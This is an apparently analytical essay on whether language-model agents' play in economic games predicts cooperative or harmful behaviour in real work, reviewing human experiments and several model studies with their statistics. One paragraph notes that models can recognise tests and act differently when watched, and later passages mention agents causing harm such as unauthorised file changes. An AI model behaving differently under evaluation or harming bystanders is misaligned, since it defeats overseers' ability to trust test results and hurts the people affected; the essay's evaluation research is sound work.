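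Running so many versions would be expensive, since a single pass through MAMUBench's 74 scenarios with talking teams of Claude Opus 5 uses about 3.4 billion tokens. Researchers could save money by running the extra versions only on scenarios where a team had failed, but they would have to rerun the original version as well, because a success on the second attempt may be due to chance. When failed episodes in the personal assistant environment were rerun unchanged, Opus 5's teams succeeded in 46% of them.

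## Whether scores in games predict behaviour elsewhere

Group tasks resemble an agent's real work more closely than games do, but they cost far more to run. If a few short games could predict how an agent will treat people at work, companies could screen models cheaply before deploying them. Economists have studied for decades whether games predict how people behave elsewhere, and much of what they have found is discouraging.

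### Sports-card dealers in and out of the laboratory

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argue that people often look more generous in experiments than they are outside them. They write the utility of an action *a* as

*U*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*)

where *W* is the effect on the person's wealth and *M* is the moral cost or benefit. The stakes are *v*, the strength of the social norm against the action is *n*, and *s* is how closely others are watching. A selfish choice has a higher moral cost under an experimenter's eye, so the same person with the same values may share in the laboratory and not at home.

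Their best example comes from List's experiments with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although nothing obliged them to. When List sent undercover buyers to dealers at a card show, higher offers did little to improve the quality of the cards unless the buyer could have the quality checked and might come back. Much of the dealers' apparent fairness in the laboratory had depended on being watched.

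People also give less when the experimenter can't identify them. In one dictator game that Levitt and List describe, 22 of 48 people gave away at least $3 of $10 under ordinary conditions, but only 12 of 77 did so when the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what.

Versions of the problems Levitt and List describe in experiments on people also arise with language models. Models can often recognise a test, and their play changes with the name of a game or its actions, much as people defect at different rates when the same game is called "Community" or "Wall Street". The stakes also differ, because a model has no money of its own to lose in a game or in deployment, but its choices in deployment can cause other people large losses. Levitt and List's theory gives good reason to expect agents to behave differently in deployment than in games, but it doesn't predict whether they will behave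 better or worse.

### Seven games and one request for help

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, compared people's behaviour in games with their everyday behaviour. They recruited 363 volunteers in London, who came to the laboratory on three days. On the second day, the volunteers played seven games for money, including dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. On the third, they did an unrelated task, received £30 in notes and coins, and met a research assistant on their way out. The assistant asked each of them for one of five things: help carrying boxes, the loan of a phone, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself.

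Most people helped with the boxes (88%) and lent their phones (70%), and between 33% and 58% gave money, depending on the cause. But their play in the games hardly predicted who would help. Of 48 correlations between game decisions and responses to the requests, one was statistically significant at the 5% level, fewer than the two or three expected by chance.

Each person received only one request, so only 44 to 73 people faced each one. With 50 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. Earlier research is also inconclusive. Of the 26 studies that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez sort by result, seven found a link between games and field behaviour, five found none and 14 had mixed results. They suspect that journals prefer positive findings.

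Decisions in the games did correlate with one another, and about two-thirds of the correlations were significant. Correlations between games are therefore weak evidence that any of them predicts behaviour outside games, which matters for the studies of models below.

### Why a single act is hard to predict

Scores in games may predict behaviour poorly partly because the measurements are noisy. For example, somebody who usually helps strangers may refuse to lend a phone because the battery is low. In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) recorded people's prosocial acts for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. Game play correlated weakly with single acts but substantially more strongly with behaviour added up over time.

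A standard formula from statistics explains why. If *ρ* is the true correlation between two qualities, the correlation that researchers observe is about

*r* = *ρ*√(*R*₁*R*₂)

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of variation in each that isn't random error. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, one game has a reliability of 0.6 and one day's helping has a reliability of 0.3. The observed correlation is then only 0.25. Averaging *k* similar measures raises a reliability *R* to *kR*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*R*). Seven games and 14 days would have reliabilities of about 0.91 and 0.86, and the observed correlation would rise to 0.53.

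Researchers can easily remove random error from a model's score in a game by repeating the game hundreds of times. Repetition doesn't remove an error that recurs every time, such as a reaction to one word in the prompt. To test whether the score predicts behaviour elsewhere, researchers also need many observations of the agent at work, which repeating the game doesn't provide.

### The weakest-link and O-ring games

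Kumar and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to link models' scores in games to their behaviour elsewhere. They had 41 open models, with between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters, play six games and then work in science teams. By default, ten copies of one model played each game in two groups of five.

Four of the games are variants of familiar dilemmas: a collective-risk game, a public goods game, and a common-pool game with and without punishment. In the common-pool game, each of ten players takes up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. The remaining tokens are tripled and split equally among them. A player who leaves one more token in the pool loses 0.7 tokens overall and gives the other nine a total of 2.7, so taking less means sacrificing some of one's own payoff to benefit the group.

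The other two games are different. In the weakest-link game, each player chooses an effort *e*ᵢ from 0 to 10 and receives

2 × (the lowest effort of all ten players) − *e*ᵢ

If everyone chooses 10, each player gets 10. If one player drops to 3, that player gets 3 and the other nine lose 4 each, so dropping hurts everyone, including the player who does it. A selfish player who expects the other nine to choose 10 will also choose 10, while a generous player who expects somebody to choose 0 has no reason to make any effort. High effort is therefore better evidence that a player expects high effort from the others than that it cares about them.

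The O-ring game takes its name from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each player withdraws between 0 and 10 units from a shared pool of 200, pays 1 for each unit, and uses the units to do better work. If *W* is the total withdrawn by all ten players, a team of five produces

1000 × (200 − *W*)/200 × (*w*₁/10) × (*w*₂/10) × … × (*w*₅/10)

where *w*₁ to *w*₅ are its members' withdrawals. If both teams produce at least 50, every player receives 20.

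| Everyone withdraws | Each team produces | Each player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 23 | −5 |
| 6 | 54 | 14 |
| 10 | 500 | 10 |

The best common withdrawal is 6. If one player then withdraws 5, that player's team produces only about 46 and everyone loses the reward, so a selfish player who expects the others to withdraw 6 also withdraws 6. A player who withdraws nothing ruins the team. Withdrawing 10 is wasteful but not greedy in the usual sense, because each unit reduces the player's own payoff and the team's output rises.

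### Science teams on a shared budget

Kumar and colleagues then gave the same models a longer task. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence to prepare a dataset, build a statistical model, evaluate it and write a report. The data were synthetic, with known answers, and concerned animal populations, faulty sensors, medical biomarkers or the location of natural resources. The teams shared a budget of between $0.50 and $10, and the prompt included a warning that the project would fail if they spent it all before finishing the report. The researchers ran the task 17,388 times, under 3,473 combinations of model and conditions.

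GPT-5.4 mini rated each report for accuracy (whether the findings match the known answers), quality (methods and presentation) and completeness (whether all seven expected sections have real content). In a check of 50 reports, its ratings differed from human experts' by between 0.7 and 0.8 points on average, on a five-point scale.

Kumar and colleagues used a measurement-error model to link the games to the reports. A language model's average effort over 50 games is an estimate of how it tends to play, and another 50 games would give a slightly different figure. Treating the estimate as exact usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, as in the formula above. The measurement-error model treats each average as the true tendency plus random error. It gives less weight to averages from erratic play and includes the remaining uncertainty in the final result.

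They also controlled for model size, whether the model was a reasoning variant, and scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge and mathematics. Without these controls, a link between games and reports could simply mean that capable models are good at both.

### Mixed signs

The table shows how much each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes when the measure of a model's behaviour in a game rises by one standard deviation and the other variables stay the same. The figure in brackets is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

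| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| O-ring withdrawal | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Common-pool extraction | −0.065 | +0.651 | (+0.043) |
| Common-pool extraction, with punishment | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Public goods contribution to own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Collective-risk contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |

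Only O-ring withdrawal has the same sign in all three columns. Players contribute in this game by withdrawing units, but Kumar and colleagues interpret withdrawal as poor cooperation, and their conclusion describes these models as withdrawing from joint work. A larger withdrawal helps the team up to 6 and is mostly waste beyond that, so a single straight-line coefficient can't distinguish a model that contributes usefully from one that withdraws too much.

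A simpler explanation is that some models tend to choose large numbers whatever the game. Several small models, including Qwen3 4B, chose almost the maximum in three games. They made efforts of 9.9 to 10 in the weakest-link game, extracted 9.5 to 10 from the common pool, and contributed 8.7 to 9.8 per round in the collective-risk game, where 1 per player would have been enough. These choices look cooperative in the first game, greedy in the second and wasteful in the third, but the same tendency could explain all three. If such models also withdraw close to 10 in the O-ring game, the coefficient may partly measure how badly they adapt to the rules.

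The other rows don't support a general claim that cooperative models do better work. Models that put in more effort in the weakest-link game write more accurate reports, but also worse and less complete ones. Models that extract more from the common pool write reports that the judge rates more highly. Models that contribute more in the public goods game write less accurate and less complete reports. Models that extract more under threat of punishment write more complete reports, so every clear result for completeness outside the O-ring game links cooperation with less complete reports.

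The largest coefficients are the least trustworthy because they come from two common-pool games that are nearly identical. Models that extract a lot in one game probably do so in the other, so an analysis has little basis for separating the games' effects and can produce large coefficients with opposite signs. A model that extracts one standard deviation more in both games has a predicted quality score only 0.13 higher (0.651 − 0.520). The control for general knowledge also has a negative coefficient for quality and completeness, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to overlap between the predictors. That overlap is a good reason not to interpret the other signs individually either.

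### How robust the prediction is

Kumar and colleagues call the prediction robust, and some of their checks support this. Their main analysis estimates game behaviour together with its link to the reports, so the reports could influence the estimates of how models play. When they instead estimated game behaviour from the games alone, most coefficients kept the same sign and the O-ring results changed little. But the largest coefficient fell from 0.651 to 0.418, and the link between weakest-link effort and completeness was no longer clear.

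The small number of models is a bigger problem than measurement error. A model's game scores are the same in all its science runs, so thousands of runs provide only 41 different sets of game scores. The 41 models come from 12 families, and the analysis uses six game measures and five controls to tell them apart. The statistical method addresses measurement error, but that error was already small. Even for the noisiest game average, it would account for only about 6% of the variation between models.

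The equation for the reports also leaves out a separate term for each model's own strengths and weaknesses. It therefore treats about 85 conditions per model as if they were independent evidence about the games. If a tenth of the unexplained variation came from differences between models, the proper margins of error would be larger by a factor of about

√(1 + 84 × 0.1) ≈ 3.1

The one-tenth is only an illustration, but margins that wide would make the association between weakest-link effort and accuracy indistinguishable from zero. The O-ring results would still hold. A stricter test would fit the equation without one whole model family, such as Qwen3, and then predict that family's reports.

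In one of the study's experiments, prompting agents to think about what the others know and intend made them play slightly closer to the group's best outcome. The same kind of prompt made the science reports a little more complete (by 0.023) but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. This is a further reason for doubt, because if cooperation in games and good teamwork had the same cause, a change that improved the first should also have improved the second. Models that played more cooperatively also didn't use clearly more cooperative language in their team discussions.

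Even if game scores predicted report scores perfectly, we would learn little about kindness, because all the agents in a science team had the same goal and nobody outside the team could suffer from their choices. An agent could write excellent reports with its teammates and still cancel a stranger's appointment. The games may work as a quick screen for teamwork, since one pass through all six takes a median of 1.5 minutes, against 10.4 for one science run, but screening for harm would require a different outcome measure. The study also excluded the leading commercial models, partly so that the judges would never rate their own reports.

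### Generous on a menu, selfish in a game

Abels and colleagues tested whether language models show the same preferences in isolated choices as in games. They gave three recent open models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) 15 sets of isolated choices, such as ways of dividing money or paying for an environmental benefit. The models also played a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a common-pool game of one to five rounds. Their partner in these games was scripted, and the prompt told them the rule it followed.

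For both kinds of test, the researchers estimated the weights in one formula:

*U* = (1/10) · {*m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *gE*}

*X* is the model's own money, *Y* is the partner's and *E* is the environmental outcome. The weights *m*, *q* and *g* measure concern for money, for equality and for the environment, and *a* is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. The method also allows for mistakes by assuming that a model picks better options more often than worse ones, and that it may plan badly, repeat its last move or choose at random.

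Without a persona, all three models had an *a* of about one half in the isolated choices, so they weighted the partner's money about as much as their own. In the games, *a* was close to zero. This difference can change whether a model contributes. For example, a contribution might cost the player 0.6 and give the partner 0.8. If we ignore equality and the environment, contributing is worth −0.3 + 0.4 = +0.1 when *a* = ½, so the model contributes. When *a* = 0, it is worth −0.6, so the model keeps its money. The models also gave less weight to the environment in the games.

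Poor planning can't fully explain the gap, because even in the last round, with nothing left to plan for, the models kept more for themselves than their isolated choices predicted. The disclosed rule may explain some of it, since it suggests that the partner is a program, and there is little reason to care about a program's earnings. Abels and colleagues also used only one description of each game, so the wording could have contributed.

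Play in one game was a better predictor of play in another. The researchers used the weights and error tendencies from one game, unchanged, to predict choices in the next. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as those from a perfect planner given the priorities in the model's instructions.

This result comes from models given 23 different personas, such as one that cares only about its own money. It therefore mostly shows that models follow an instruction to be selfish or generous in more than one game, not that a model has a stable character of its own. The effect of the instructions also varied between games. For a persona that cared only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight averaged 0.99 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the common-pool game.

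People show a similar pattern. The method in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* predicts a person's play in one game from their play in others. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's volunteers were also fairly consistent across games, but their play didn't predict which of them would lend a phone.

### Validity tests for a benchmark

A benchmark of prosocial behaviour usually has no answer key, since people disagree about how much an agent should give. Alexander and Kling borrow a set of checks from economics for such cases, one of which is their water-tax test. They note that earlier work on benchmark validity, including Bean and colleagues' *Measuring what matters* (2025), mostly examines tests with correct answers. The table applies Alexander and Kling's checks to social tests.

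| Check | Question for a test of prosocial behaviour |
|---|---|
| Content | Does the prompt describe a real conflict of interest, and could the model be recalling a known answer? |
| Theory | Do choices respond to costs and to effects on others, and ignore labels and the order of options? |
| Convergence | Do different wordings, formats and games give the same verdict? |
| Reliability | Does the result hold across repetitions and versions of the model? |
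| Incentives | Does the test reward saying what the user wants to hear? |
| Consequences | Does the model act differently when it believes the stakes are real? |
| Criterion | Does the choice match what the agent does when it acts? |

A model can pass one check and fail another. Claude Haiku 4.5 advised accepting the water tax every time, even at $3,000 a year. But when Alexander and Kling asked it to name the highest acceptable tax, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, even though the household in that version was richer. A researcher who used only the yes-or-no format would have missed the contradiction.

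A model can also be coherent without being right. Alexander and Kling point out that a simple rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income, could pass their theoretical tests. In a social game, an agent that always maximises its own payoff would respond sensibly to every change in incentives, so it would do well on such tests. The tests can show that a benchmark measures something real, but people still have to decide whether the behaviour it measures is good.

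### From simulated work to deployed agents

The criterion check, which tests whether scores predict behaviour in real use, matters most for deployment, but neither the 41-model study nor the comparison of preferences includes it. Abels and colleagues compared choices in tests with choices in other tests. The science teams did realistic work, but in a simulation with synthetic data. Kumar and colleagues write that none of the earlier game studies they reviewed had tested predictions even for realistic collaborative tasks. This research therefore provides no direct evidence that a game score predicts how a deployed agent treats people.

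A study of whether models' game scores predict their behaviour elsewhere would need many models. Researchers need about 85 independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and models from the same family are far from independent. They would also have to combine each agent's conduct over many tasks, because a single booking or code change is a noisy measure of how an agent usually behaves. Finally, they would have to measure what happened to other people, such as unauthorised changes to their files or lost appointments, and account for the difficulty of each agent's work.

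Companies that run agents could work around the shortage of models to compare by varying the instructions given to one model. They could write 20 versions of the instructions, score each version in several games, and assign the versions at random to comparable jobs with safeguards in place. If the versions that share more in games also cause less harm at work, the games are useful for choosing between instructions for that model. Finding out whether the games also help in choosing between models would still require comparing several models.
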